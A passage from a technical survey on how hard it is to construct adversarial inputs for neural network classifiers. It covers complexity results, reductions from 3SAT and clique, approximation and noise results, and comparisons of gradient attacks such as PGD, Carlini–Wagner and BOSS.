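The proof works for a target class, because the class condition can be written as linear inequalities on the logits, but usually not for a target probability distribution, because softmax uses powers of e.

In an example of our own, the small network again has an L∞ budget of 0.2, and the target output is (0.45, 0.55) with no tolerance. The logit difference must then be ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2007, so the gap between x1 and x2 must be about 0.55017. Solutions exist because the budget allows gaps of up to 0.6. The logarithm is irrational, because e raised to any nonzero fraction is irrational, and this makes the gap irrational too. Two fractions can't differ by an irrational number, so every solution has at least one irrational coordinate, whose digits can't be written out in full.

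The definition of BOSS allows this instance, but the instance has no certificate of the kind described in the BOSS paper. The activation pattern still shows that a solution exists, because with the pattern (on, off) the logit difference can take any value from −2 to 0.4, which includes the required value. With three or more labels, however, each probability depends on a sum of several exponentials, so finding the range of a single number is no longer enough.

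A positive tolerance reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it. The checker has to compare an irrational probability with a limit, and if the two are very close, it may need many digits to determine which is larger. The BOSS paper gives no bound on the number of digits needed.

In the clique reduction, the target probabilities are irrational. Replacing the target distribution with a target class, as in the previous section, avoids both difficulties. That version has rational weights and a linear constraint on the logits, so it is in NP, and it is NP-complete with an L1 or L2 budget. The paper's definition of BOSS allows any distance functions and any target distribution, and we know of no proof that this general problem is in NP.

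### Smooth activation functions

In networks with squaring units, solutions can be irrational or exponentially long. Theorists place such problems in a class called ∃ℝ. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2022) defines the theory of the reals as the set of all true sentences about the real numbers. Its existential part contains those of the form "some real numbers satisfy these polynomial equations and inequalities." A problem is in ∃ℝ if it reduces to deciding whether a sentence of this form is true. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger. It lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

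Wurm (2023), in *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, classified input synthesis by activation function, for networks with rational weights and linear inequalities on inputs and outputs:

- If the activation is piecewise linear with rational coefficients but not linear, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it is any polynomial that isn't linear, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete.
- If it is the exponential function or one of various S-shaped (sigmoidal) functions, the problem is ∃ℝ-hard.

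Three squaring units can multiply two numbers, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. A network of them can therefore express any system of polynomial equations. Exponentials also give products, because e^a times e^b is e^(a + b). A ReLU network can't multiply two of its inputs exactly. SSIM consists of ratios of polynomials, so finding an input that a ReLU network assigns to a target class and that stays within an SSIM limit is a problem in ∃ℝ, but we don't know whether it is in NP.

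Multiplication can also enter through the weights. Wurm considers an attacker who can alter the network's input and also change each stored weight within a small range. A weight multiplies the value that passes through it, so the conditions now contain products of two unknowns. The problem is then ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit just passes on its weighted sum, and narrower ranges for the weights don't make it easier. With fixed weights, the same networks are easy to analyse with a single linear program.

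For S-shaped functions, the problem may be harder than anything in ∃ℝ. The sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)) isn't a polynomial, so a polynomial system can't describe it directly. Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and exponentials, and nobody knows the answer. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that such an algorithm exists if and only if there is one that decides, for networks with sigmoid, tanh and related activations, whether some input and its output satisfy a given condition. There may therefore be no algorithm for exact verification of these networks.

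Short certificates exist again if we allow a small error. Sigmoid, tanh and ReLU never have a slope above 1, so each layer can magnify a change in its inputs only by a factor that depends on its weights. In a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and weights between −2 and 2, each layer magnifies the largest change by at most 2,000, and the whole network by about 10³³. Knowing the input to about 40 decimal places is therefore enough to know the output to six. If the checker may accept inputs that miss the constraints by a tiny margin, we can round any exact solution and use the result as the certificate. The same paper cites a matching result that computing the largest and smallest output to within a given error is NP-complete for both smooth and piecewise linear activations.

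### Networks as computers run them

In practice, networks use finite-precision numbers rather than real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the main machine-learning libraries use 32-bit numbers by default and that some accelerators use 16 or 8 bits. At 32 bits per number, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 0.6 megabytes, so any such image is short enough to serve as a certificate. The checker can also evaluate softmax or SSIM as the computer would, including rounding errors, and get a definite answer. The one-sentence argument in the BOSS paper is therefore correct for networks in such a format.

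However, this problem differs from the exact one and can have different answers. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They say discrepancies of this kind can invalidate many safety proofs that assume real numbers.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, work out how rounding affects the complexity for ReLU networks. They compare constraints stated as a set of linear inequalities, as before, with constraints stated in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs and can therefore describe regions that aren't convex. They also distinguish networks whose weights are already in the finite format from networks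 with rational weights and a separate rounding instruction, such as "round everything to 16 bits".

| Network and arithmetic | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| rational weights, exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not considered |
| weights already in the finite format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| rational weights, with a fixed-point format to round to | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
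| rational weights, with a floating-point format whose exponent has constant width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| rational weights, with any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

(A fixed-point number has a set number of digits after the point, while a floating-point number has an exponent that moves the point. NEXPTIME is like NP, but with exponentially long certificates and exponential time to check them.)

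Rounding doesn't make the problem easy. The hardness proof for the second row reduces from satisfiability and uses only the weights 0, ±½ and ±1, which any reasonable number format can represent exactly. The number of bits in the format does have to increase with the size of the formula, though only slowly, because some sums in the network can be as large as the number of clauses.

The entries above NP again come from the length of the numbers. The instruction "use 1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but a single input value in that format is a million bits long, so a solution can be exponentially longer than the instance. Henzinger and colleagues proved the PSPACE-hardness result in 2021, and Alsmann and colleagues say that readers have wrongly taken it to mean that rounding makes verification harder. They attribute the increase to the richer constraints. Their own table shows that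 the increase requires both the bit-vector constraints and the separately stated format, since the problem remains NP-complete with bit-vector constraints alone.

We are less sure of the three NP-complete entries for separately stated formats. The proof that short inputs are enough uses the size bound for exact linear programs, but a network that rounds after every operation does not satisfy those linear equations exactly. The proof also assumes that rounding the weights takes polynomial time, which is doubtful if the format has exponentially many bits. Neither concern affects an ordinary 32-bit network, which belongs in the second row.

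## Which restrictions keep the problem hard, and which make it easy?

Practical instances of the problem may be simpler than those in the clique proofs. The network may have few inputs or few distinct weights, the budget may be tiny, or an input that is nearly the closest may be good enough. Only a few of these restrictions make the problem easy.

### A logical formula as a network

The simplest hard networks come from 3SAT, the version of satisfiability in which a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or".

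Sälzer and Lange turn a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer and one output. Each variable has an input x_i between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. A literal has the value x_i, or 1 − x_i if it is negated, and s_j is the sum of the three literal values in clause j. The network computes

y = Σ_i [max(0, ½ − x_i) + max(0, x_i − ½)] − Σ_j max(0, 1 − s_j),

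and the output constraint is y = n/2.

The two units for variable i add up to |x_i − ½|. This is ½ if x_i is 0 or 1, and less anywhere in between, so the first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. In that case s_j counts the true literals in clause j, and the clause's unit is zero if at least one of them is true and otherwise subtracts 1 from the output. The output therefore never exceeds n/2, and it equals n/2 only if the inputs encode an assignment that makes every clause true.

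Take the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c). The network has eight hidden units and computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1).

The target is 1.5.

| Input (a, b, c) | First three terms | First clause subtracts | Second clause subtracts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
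| (0.9, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither clause subtracts anything, but the output is still far below the target because none of the inputs is 0 or 1.

The inputs with every coordinate between 0 and 1 are exactly the points within L∞ distance ½ of (½, …, ½). Finding an input in this box that gives a chosen output is therefore an input synthesis problem with that point as the reference input and an L∞ budget of ½, the case the BOSS reduction did not cover.

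The problem here also stays hard if the attacker only needs y to exceed n/2 − ½, rather than equal an exact value. Our argument for this assumes that each clause contains three different variables. If no assignment satisfies the formula, rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves some clause false. The first sum falls short of n/2 by the total distance that the inputs moved, and the false clause subtracts at least 1 minus the distance that its own three inputs moved. Together these losses come to at least 1, so y is at most n/2 − 1, which is below the threshold. Comparing y with a second, constant logit of n/2 − ½ turns the problem into a targeted attack on a two-label classifier.

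### Smaller budgets

A budget of ½ lets an attacker turn any grey pixel black or white, and real attacks use much less. However, a smaller budget doesn't remove the hardness. To get a budget of δ around any reference input r, replace each x_i in the formula for y by

½ + (x_i − r_i)/(2δ).

As x_i goes from r_i − δ to r_i + δ, this expression goes from 0 to 1, so the new network gives the same answers as the old one. Only the hidden layer's weights and constants change. For δ = 0.01, the weights become 50 times larger.

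We can also keep the weights small. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weighted input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can multiply the whole function by 2δ and return the hidden weights to 1 and −1. This shrinks the output gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas from 1 to 2δ, or 0.02 in the example. In this construction, a small budget therefore requires either large weights or a small output gap.

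### Three weight values, or two

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even if all weights and constants come from the set {−c, 0, d}, for any positive fractions c and d. They prove this in response to the possible objection that a trained network is unlikely to contain the particular weights that the reduction uses.

In the simplest case, c = d = 1, each variable has two inputs, a and −a, where a is 1 for true and −1 for false. One output computes 1 − max(0, −a) − max(0, a), which is 1 − |a|. The output constraint requires this to be zero, so a must be 1 or −1. Other parts of the network compute "or" for each clause and add up the results. The restriction on the weights also makes the network larger, with eight layers and 2n + 1 outputs, and the network needs some units that pass on their weighted sum unchanged. The constraints include no distance budget, but they already force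 each input to one of a few values, so adding an L∞ budget around zero that is large enough to include those values would not exclude any solutions.

The published "or" has a sign error. A true literal increases the value of the clause's ReLU unit when it should switch the unit off. We found that passing the literals through one more layer with weight −c corrects this without introducing a new weight, so the theorem still holds.

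If c equals d and the input constraints may relate several inputs to each other, the problem remains hard even when the only weights are −c and c. It also remains hard for pure ReLU networks in which each unit has at most two incoming connections.

### Networks that are linear near the reference

Without activation functions, the problem becomes easy. Let g(x) be the target's logit minus the current label's logit. In a linear network with two labels, g(x) = w·x + b for some list of weights w and a constant b. If g is negative at the reference input, the nearest point on the decision boundary has a closed formula:

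| Distance | Distance to the boundary | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | \|g\| / (largest \|w_i\|) | change only the coordinate with the largest weight |
| L2 | \|g\| / √(Σ w_i²) | move in the direction of w |
| L∞ | \|g\| / Σ \|w_i\| | change every coordinate with a nonzero weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight |

These formulas also work inside one linear piece of a ReLU network. The small network from the first section has g = 4(x1 − x2) − 2 wherever x1 is at least x2. At (0.6, 0.4), g is −1.2 and the weights are 4 and −4, so the distances are 0.3 in L1, about 0.21 in L2 and 0.15 in L∞, as in that section. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the L2 formula in this way to show that adversarial examples exist. A small margin |g| or a steep slope brings the boundary close. If the computed point lies outside the reference's piece, the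 formula may give the wrong distance. Even if it lies inside, another piece may contain a closer solution.

The formulas also leave out limits on the inputs. From (0.95, 0.9), the L∞ formula gives (1.175, 0.675), which is out of range. With such limits, or with more than two labels, a linear program still finds the closest input under L1 or L∞ in polynomial time.

The problem is also easy for networks with few ReLU units. Fixing which units are active leaves a linear program, so one can try every activation pattern, which takes about a million linear programs for 20 units. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem is therefore in P if the number of ReLU units is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

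Only units that can switch on or off within the budget add to the difficulty. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses bounds on each unit's weighted input to sort units into those that are always on, always off, or could be either. In our small network, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 around (0.6, 0.4), x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 is at most 0.45. This keeps the first hidden unit on and the second off, so the network is linear throughout the region.

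For a given network and reference input, reducing the budget usually makes the problem easier because fewer units can switch. This is consistent with the rescaling argument, since rescaling also changes the network. In the rescaled 3SAT network, the reference input lies exactly where all 2n variable units switch, so they can still switch however small the budget is. A typical photograph would not lie exactly where so many units switch, although a large network may still have many units close to switching.

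### Few inputs

If a network has few inputs, most of its conceivable activation patterns never occur. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off across a line in the plane. 300 such lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable patterns for 300 units. With d inputs and n units in that layer, the number of regions grows no faster than n^d.

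Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a list of regions on which the layers processed so far compute a linear function. It stores that function with each region, along with the inequalities that define the region. For each hidden layer, the algorithm divides the regions along the surfaces where the new units switch and discards pieces with no interior. Finally, it solves a linear program in each remaining region. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, the running time is n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the instance.

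This bound is polynomial if the number of inputs d and the number of hidden layers h are both fixed, but the exponent grows quickly as they increase. For a network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, like the collision-avoidance networks, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. For images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, it is far too large to be useful.

Froese and colleagues prove that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no algorithm runs in time ρ(d) · N^o(d), whatever the function ρ, where d is the number of inputs and N is the size of the instance. Here o(d) means an exponent that grows more slowly than d, and the hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n). The result probably rules out running times in which d affects only a separate factor, such as 2^d · N². For d = 10 and N = 1,000, that would be about a billion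 steps, compared with 10^30 for N^d. Simple enumeration of the regions is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case in how its running time depends on d.

The proof uses the clique network described earlier, which has one input per colour. It turns a search for a clique of k colours into a network problem with k inputs, so a faster algorithm for networks with few inputs would also find small cliques faster than the hypothesis allows. A reduction that needs one input per vertex, like the one in the BOSS paper, could not show this.

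This lower bound holds even for networks with one hidden layer whose units add no constants. To remove the constants, Froese and colleagues add one more input and multiply each constant by that input or its absolute value. Multiplying the new network's input by a positive number then multiplies its output by the same number. If any input gives a positive output, so do scaled-down copies of it arbitrarily close to zero. Deciding whether the output can be positive near the all-zero reference is therefore hard for every positive L1, L2 or L∞ budget, without any change to the network.

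### One input and many layers

Limiting the number of inputs makes the problem easy only if the depth is also limited. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, if the number of layers can grow.

The single input x has to encode a whole assignment of true and false. Bournez and colleagues write x in base 4 and use only the digits 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. Numbers that start with a 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that start with a 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can be constant on each of these intervals and change in the gap between them, so a few units can compute the first digit. Later layers extract the remaining digits and evaluate the clauses. Binary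 digits would not work because they leave no such gap. The first binary digit of x changes abruptly at ½, and the output of a ReLU network can't jump.

Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode no assignment, and the network must reject them. To detect them, a small block of layers, two units wide, computes an error. After n repetitions of the block, this error is zero only very close to the 2^n valid codes. The layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify small differences exponentially, and the error must remain detectable after them. The block achieves this with weights that take few bits to write, because it repeats the same pattern at every scale.

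With one unit per layer, the problem is in P, since such a network computes a function that never changes direction and has few linear pieces. The cases of two and three units per layer are open. (Three are enough for hardness if only exact codes count as inputs.)

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, reach the same conclusion for width 4 by a different method. They build a block of layers that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, when applied repeatedly to its own output. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every block whether some starting point in a given box ever leads to a given output region.

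The same paper considers networks of width 6 with smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. Exact questions about these networks may be undecidable, so the paper allows a tolerance. The answer must be yes if some output comes within δ of the target region and no if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it can be either in between. This version is NP-complete even at this width.

### An input that is nearly the closest

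An attacker rarely needs the closest possible input. An algorithm that always found one at most twice as far away would often be enough. For some NP-hard problems, such approximations are easy to find.

Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n for the L1 version, where n is the number of units in the network and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2, but the theorem concerns growing families of networks and gives no bound for a network of any particular size. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even some running times longer than polynomial are not enough to guarantee this factor.

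Weng and colleagues state the result for verifiers, which return a distance r within which no input gives the chosen output, and they measure how far r falls short of the true minimum. The result also applies to attacks. If an attack always finds an input at most α times as far away as the closest one, then dividing the distance it finds by α gives a valid r that is too small by a factor of at most α.

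The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that together they contain every element. A simplified construction of our own shows the connection. Give each set an input x, with zero as its reference value, and let two ReLU units compute

10 max(0, x − 0.9) − 10 max(0, x − 1),

which is zero up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. For each element, a unit in the next layer is zero only if these values add up to at least 1 over the sets containing that element. The output constraint requires all of these units to be zero.

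Every element must then belong to a set whose input is above 0.9, so the sets with such inputs form a cover. If the smallest cover has s sets, the closest suitable input has an L1 distance between 0.9s and s. An algorithm that approximates the distance therefore also approximates the size of the smallest cover, which is known to be hard. This version rules out an approximation factor proportional to ln n, rather than ln n itself. If the sets together contain every element, setting every input to 1 satisfies the constraint, so the only difficulty is finding a suitable input that is close.

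Approximating the smallest distance can be hard even within a factor larger than logarithmic. In another extension of our own, we take the clique network of Froese and colleagues, whose output can be positive only if the wanted clique exists, and use the all-zero reference input. We add an input x_0 and add max(0, x_0 − R) to the output, where R is a large number. A high enough x_0 always makes the output positive, so a suitable input is known from the start. But as long as x_0 is at most R, the output can be positive only if the clique exists. If M is the largest code number in the clique network, the closest suitable input is within an L∞ distance of M from the reference if there is a clique, and more than R away if there isn't.

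R can be any constant multiple of M, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, for any constant c, a solution at most c times as far from the given input as the closest one. The argument also works for L1 and L2 with a slightly larger R. These instances are more artificial than those from set cover. If we shrink the inputs to the range of pixel values, the hidden weights must grow in proportion to R, whereas the set-cover network needs only moderate weights.

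### Random noise in the weights

The hard networks in this section all have carefully chosen weights. If the hardness depended on their exact values, a small random change to each weight might remove it. Researchers study this with smoothed analysis, in which an adversary chooses an instance, random noise alters its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise. It explains why the simplex method for linear programming is usually fast even though it takes exponential time on some inputs.

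*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) studies networks with weights and constants between −1 and 1. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of these numbers, then rounds the result to a fixed number of binary digits and limits it to the range from −2 to 2. The noise doesn't affect the input box or the output threshold.

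The theorem applies to noise with σ = 2^−11, or about 0.0005. If a verifier is always correct and its expected running time under this noise is polynomial for every original network, then NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with error probability at most one third. Complexity theorists generally believe that NP is not contained in BPP, and if they are right, no such verifier exists. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs per hidden unit.

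The proof uses a network similar to the 3SAT network above. Each clause has three units, one per literal, that compute max(0, v − ½), where v is the literal's value, and have an output weight of ⅔. A fourth unit computes max(0, L − ⅓), where L is the average of the three literals' values, and has an output weight of −1. If one literal is true, the first three units contribute ⅓ in total and the fourth contributes 0. If two are true, the contributions are ⅔ and −⅓, and if all three are true, they are 1 and −⅔. A true clause therefore adds ⅓ to the output, and a false clause adds 0. Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If u is the smallest number of the m clauses that an assignment can make false, the largest possible output is therefore (m − u)/3.

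In the 3SAT network of Sälzer and Lange, an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that makes only one clause false. The gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is then 1 regardless of the size of the network, and the combined noise from thousands of weights could exceed it. Soltanalian uses a known result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The largest output is then m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

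The noise's effect on the output also grows in proportion to m, but more slowly. Its expected size is at most about 0.009m, even if every change pushes in the same direction. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore be used to solve the original problem by adding noise to the network, running the verifier, and stopping it if it takes far longer than expected.

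The paper also numerically compares two families of networks made of repeated blocks, using the noise level at which a sufficient condition for an unchanged answer held half the time. When every block contributed to the gap, this level stayed near 0.0011 as the number of blocks rose from 1 to 128. When only one block contributed, it fell below 0.00001.

The paper is a single-author technical report. The author acknowledges relying substantially on language models to explore the proof and draft the text. We checked the formula for the largest output and the noise estimate by hand and found both correct.

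The result would also rule out a fast attack that is guaranteed to find a suitable input in these noisy networks whenever one exists, because such an attack could replace the verifier in the argument. But the theorem still starts from a worst-case network and adds only a little noise. It doesn't rule out fast exact methods for trained networks, networks with a fixed number of inputs, or networks in which few units can switch.

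The input box also corresponds to an L∞ budget of ½. If we shrink the budget as before but keep the weights between −1 and 1, the gap shrinks while the noise stays the same, so the same proof works only if we reduce the noise level σ in proportion to the budget. For a budget of 0.01, σ would be about 0.00001. The theorem doesn't show whether larger noise would make such instances easy.

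## How do attacks relax the problem, and what do they find?

NP-hardness limits methods that must answer every instance correctly, but attack programs don't guarantee a correct answer. They replace the yes-or-no question with a number that measures how far an input is from meeting the conditions, then lower this number in small steps. Each step takes only a few times as much computation as running the network.

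### Two conditions become one sum

A penalty relaxation drops both the distance budget and the output constraint. The attacker minimises a weighted sum instead:

distance loss + λ · output loss.

The distance loss grows as the input moves away from the reference, and the output loss grows as the output moves away from the target. The weight λ sets how much the output counts. Szegedy and colleagues used a sum of this kind, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still introduces attacks in the same way. (Papers differ in which of the two losses carries the weight.)

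Gradient descent reduces the sum by repeatedly computing its slope in every input coordinate and changing the input slightly in the downhill direction. The slopes depend only on the current activation pattern, so the method never has to go through the 2^n conceivable patterns.

The small network from the first section shows what λ does. The reference input is (0.6, 0.4) and the target is label B, which requires a gap of 0.5 between x1 and x2. We use the squared L2 distance as the distance loss and the cross-entropy, −ln p_B, as the output loss.

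| λ | Input with the smallest sum | Label | L2 distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.71, 0.29) | A | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | (0.75, 0.25) | tie | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | (0.87, 0.13) | B | 0.39 |

If λ is too small, the descent ends before the label changes, and if it is too large, the input moves further than necessary. Attackers don't know the right value in advance, so they run a new descent for each of several values.

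Carlini and Wagner made the attack less sensitive to λ by changing the output loss to

max(largest other logit − target logit, −κ).

With κ = 0, this loss is zero once the target's score matches the highest other score, so moving further doesn't reduce it. In the small network, every λ of at least 0.075 then leads to (0.75, 0.25), the closest solution. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's score is higher by κ. For example, κ = 1 requires a gap of 0.75, which gives B a probability of 0.73. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjust w, which can be any number.

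Carlini and Wagner's loss uses logits because probabilities can become almost insensitive to changes in the input. If B's logit is 20 below A's, p_B is about two in a billion and hardly changes when the input does, while the logits still respond normally. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025) give this in *JMA* as the reason the Carlini–Wagner attack often does better than attacks on the usual training loss.

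### Keeping the budget exact

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relaxes only the output constraint. As *DASH* (2025) puts it, the distance limit is a hard constraint in PGD and a soft one in the Carlini–Wagner attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) writes the step as

x ← Π(x + α · sign(gradient)).

The sign turns each slope into +1, 0 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero slope changes by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves the result back to the nearest allowed input. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each coordinate. A targeted attack uses the gradient of a score that increases as the output approaches the target.

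In the small network, increasing x1 and decreasing x2 both make label B more probable. With an L∞ budget of 0.2 and α = 0.05, the first four steps move the input from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2), where B has a probability of 0.60. A fifth step would give (0.85, 0.15), which the projection returns to (0.8, 0.2). With a budget of 0.1, the attack ends at (0.7, 0.3), where the label is A. No solution exists within that budget, but the attack doesn't prove this.

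The Frank–Wolfe method avoids the projection. At each step, it finds the allowed input that would be best if the loss were linear and moves part of the way towards it. If the allowed region is convex, an input that starts inside it stays inside. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) compared PGD with three versions of this method on three types of model and two datasets. The plain version lowered test accuracy the most in every case. The two refined versions did worse, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

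### Where the steps get stuck

The 3SAT network from the previous section shows how gradient steps can fail. For the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c), it computes

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) − max(0, a + b − c − 1).

The reference is (½, ½, ½), the inputs must stay between 0 and 1, and the target is y = 1.5. Six of the eight true-or-false assignments reach it.

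A gradient-based attack that starts at the reference input stays there because the gradient is zero. No ReLU unit has a positive weighted input at that point, and standard software sets the slope of a ReLU to zero when its input is exactly zero.

Attackers often start from a random input instead, but this doesn't always help. At (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), lowering a raises the first term by exactly as much as it increases the penalty for the first clause. The same is true for b and c, so the gradient is again zero and y stays at 0.5. From (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), small steps do lead to a solution, (1, 0, 0).

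In this network, small uphill steps never move a coordinate across ½. The attack therefore succeeds only if rounding the random start already gives a satisfying assignment, which happens with probability ¾. For this formula, following the gradient is no better than guessing an assignment. In larger formulas, several false clauses can together push a variable across ½, but the search can still end with some clauses false.

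Gradient attacks therefore aren't guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, or to find the closest one. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025), in *HO-FMN*, compare a failed attack to a search for software bugs that finds none, which doesn't prove that there are none. They also point out that several published defences only appeared to work because they made the gradients useless to the attacks that tested them. Proving that no solution exists requires other methods, such as convex relaxation.

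### How BOSS builds an input

Alkhouri and colleagues use the penalty relaxation too, but they adjust the weights of a second network instead of the pixels. This second network, the generator, produces the image:

1. Draw 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep them as the generator's fixed input z.
2. Run the generator on z to get an image x, and run the classifier on x to get a distribution p(x).
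3. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce the sum of the distance loss and λ times the output loss. The classifier's weights stay the same.
4. Test whether x meets the distance budget and the output constraint. If it doesn't, update λ and return to step 2.

Generative attacks usually need a large training set. This one trains on 80 copies of z, and the only image it uses is the reference, but the generator has to be retrained for every new reference and target.

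The paper uses one set of measures for training and another for the test in step 4. In training, the distance loss is the mean squared error and the output loss is the cross-entropy, because both give useful gradients. The test uses the distances from the problem statement, which are 1 − SSIM for images and the Jensen–Shannon distance D for distributions. D is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. An image that passes the test therefore solves the original problem, even if the relaxation is poor. If the program reaches its iteration limit first, the run does not show whether a solution exists.

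While D is larger than the tolerance δ_c, the program adds 0.001 · δ_c/D to λ. When D is smaller, it subtracts the same expression but never takes λ below zero. With δ_c = 0.2, it adds 0.0008 at D = 0.25 but only 0.00025 at D = 0.8, so λ grows most slowly when the output is furthest from the target. If δ_c is zero, λ never changes, and the test in step 4 can't succeed because it requires D to be strictly below δ_c. The algorithm therefore can't certify a solution to the instances in the paper's hardness proof, which all have zero tolerance.

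Because the target is a whole distribution, the same program can serve several purposes. In one experiment, Alkhouri and colleagues tried to lower a digit classifier's confidence in the correct label to 60% without changing the predicted label.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence in the true label | Mean SSIM | Mean D from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 98.1% | 99.1% | 1.00 | 0.03 |
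| BOSS | 98.1% | 66.7% | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| NewtonFool | 75.5% | 67.9% | 0.97 | 0.48 |

(The 0.03 for the original images is hard to interpret, since a confidence of 99% is far from the 60% target. It may refer to a different target.)

The tolerance was 0.2 and the required similarity was apparently 0.85, so on average the BOSS images only just met both conditions, as one would expect from a program that stops at the first image that passes. NewtonFool, an earlier attack, altered the images less but changed many of the labels. It lowers the confidence in the current label and has no target distribution that would keep that label the most probable.

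The program was less exact when the target was a decision boundary on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels. Two labels were each supposed to get a probability of 0.5, but the paper's three examples reached 0.54 and 0.39, 0.26 and 0.46, and 0.32 and 0.58.

### BOSS against the Carlini–Wagner attack

The main experiment tested targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels. For each test image, Alkhouri and colleagues targeted all nine labels other than the predicted one. They took the settings of the competing attacks from the original papers. The elastic-net attack (EAD) is a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalises the L1 distance.

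| Attack | Success | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | Mean confidence in the target | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 0 | 99.55% | 0.42 | 0.052 | 0.44 | 97.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 10 | 95.2% | 0.78 | 0.091 | 0.996 | 95.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, κ = 0 | 99.55% | 1.08 | 0.119 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, κ = 10 | 96.8% | 1.91 | 0.168 | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 100% | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.40 | 142.0 |
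| BOSS-T (MSE) | 100% | 1.16 | 0.105 | 0.988 | 16.6 |

BOSS-T, the version for targeted attacks, reached every target. With κ = 0, the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack changed the images much less, but its objective is to reach the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The κ = 10 row is a better comparison because the two attacks' confidence is similar. In that comparison, BOSS-T succeeded more often and took about a sixth of the time, but its mean L2 change was about 50% larger.

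The paper concludes that BOSS produces the examples with the highest confidence, but both κ = 10 rows show slightly higher confidence. BOSS was faster than the L2 and elastic-net attacks but not the L∞ attack, which took less than a second.

The L∞ attack's changes were about twice as large in L∞ distance as the L2 attack's at both values of κ, even though the L∞ attack is designed to keep that distance small. The L∞ runs probably fell well short of what the attack can achieve.

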